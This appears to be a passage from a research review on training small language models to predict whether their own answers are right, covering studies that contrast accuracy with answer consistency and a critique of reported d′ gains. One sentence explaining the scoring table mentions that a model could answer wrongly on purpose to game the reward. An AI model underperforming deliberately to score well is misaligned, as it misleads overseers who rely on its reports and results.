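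### Accuracy nearby, consistency elsewhere

The arithmetic questions in the study by Yax and colleagues include a held-out level between trained ones. A program generated 120,000 additions, subtractions and multiplications at three levels, set by the number of digits in the smaller number. The researchers held out the easiest multiplications, such as a five-digit number times a one-digit number. The training set still contained harder multiplications and equally easy additions and subtractions.

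For science and medicine, they held out whole subjects, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. They compared the trained predictions with two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option, and consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options).

If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy is 0.01, so a prediction based on consistency would be badly overconfident.

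On the held-out arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On the held-out medical subjects, they followed consistency more closely. The same was true on average across the ten models. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when the researchers tested them on science or medicine. Overall, predictions followed accuracy more closely on questions that more closely resembled the training data.

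During training on science and medicine, the models learned to follow consistency early. They learned their accuracy on the training questions only later, and this didn't carry over to the held-out subjects. Yax and colleagues compare the first skill to first-person knowledge, because the model uses a property of its own state, and the second to third-person knowledge, because an outside observer could learn the same thing from the model's record. Vision models also relied on this second kind of knowledge when they benefited from a marked record of past answers.

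The researchers repeated the training with a reading from the middle of the network, because consistency might be easy to read at the end, where the model is about to choose an answer. The predictions' average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. They still followed consistency on science and medicine, but on arithmetic they no longer followed accuracy much better than consistency. The tendency to follow consistency therefore doesn't depend on reading the final layer.

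This result is substantial, but it covers only small models answering multiple-choice questions without writing out their working. It suggests that such training may not teach a model to catch the errors it makes confidently on unfamiliar subjects.

### Trained predictions and newly learned facts

Park and colleagues combined both approaches in 2026 by training a model's judgement and changing what it knew. Their method makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights. Each copy answers factual questions and separately judges whether it knows the answers. The method then moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best.

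| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 points | 1 point |
| Wrong answer | 0 points | 1 point |

Right answers earn a separate point because a model rewarded only for accurate judgements could answer wrongly on purpose and always say that it doesn't know.

On trivia questions, training raised d′ from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02 across five small models. The improvement carried over to a prompt that let the models reply "I don't know" instead of answering. Qwen2.5 3B's choice to answer or decline matched whether it could answer correctly on 78% of questions, up from 60% before training.

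Park and colleagues then taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented events. Its accuracy on questions about them rose from 1.5% to 51.6%, but its d′ stayed about the same (0.23 before and 0.20 after). After they trained its judgement on ordinary trivia, its d′ on the invented facts rose to 0.65. They conclude that the model's judgements now drew on its new knowledge.

Their other figures make this conclusion doubtful. The accuracy, the share of correct judgements and d′ together imply how often the model answered yes. After it learned the facts, its rate of yes answers rose from about 23% to at least 45%, but it was hardly better at distinguishing the questions it got right, much like Model E's general rise in confidence. After the training on trivia, it must have answered yes to fewer than one question in a thousand, although it got half of them right. At such extreme rates, d′ magnifies tiny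 differences. For example, d′ is 0.64 if the model answers yes before 0.13% of right answers and 0.013% of wrong ones.

Training a model to predict itself can also change the behaviour it is predicting. Blandfort and Pawar found that comparing its predictions with the original results is then misleading, and they recommend measuring the trained model's behaviour again. In one of their evaluations, training improved the model's predictions about itself, but other models' average behaviour also became a better predictor of its behaviour, because the model had become more typical. Only the improvement beyond that average counts as specific to the model. They found no consistent gain in how well the model predicted its own accuracy across exam subjects.

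Fu and colleagues saved a model at several stages while it learned new facts and recorded which questions it could answer at each stage. They then trained a single add-on to predict success at all the stages. The same question could be labeled "no" at an early stage and "yes" at a later one, so the add-on couldn't get both right from the question alone. A tester can do the same but keep one stage out of the add-on's training for the final test, then check whether the predictions change on the questions the model has just learned.
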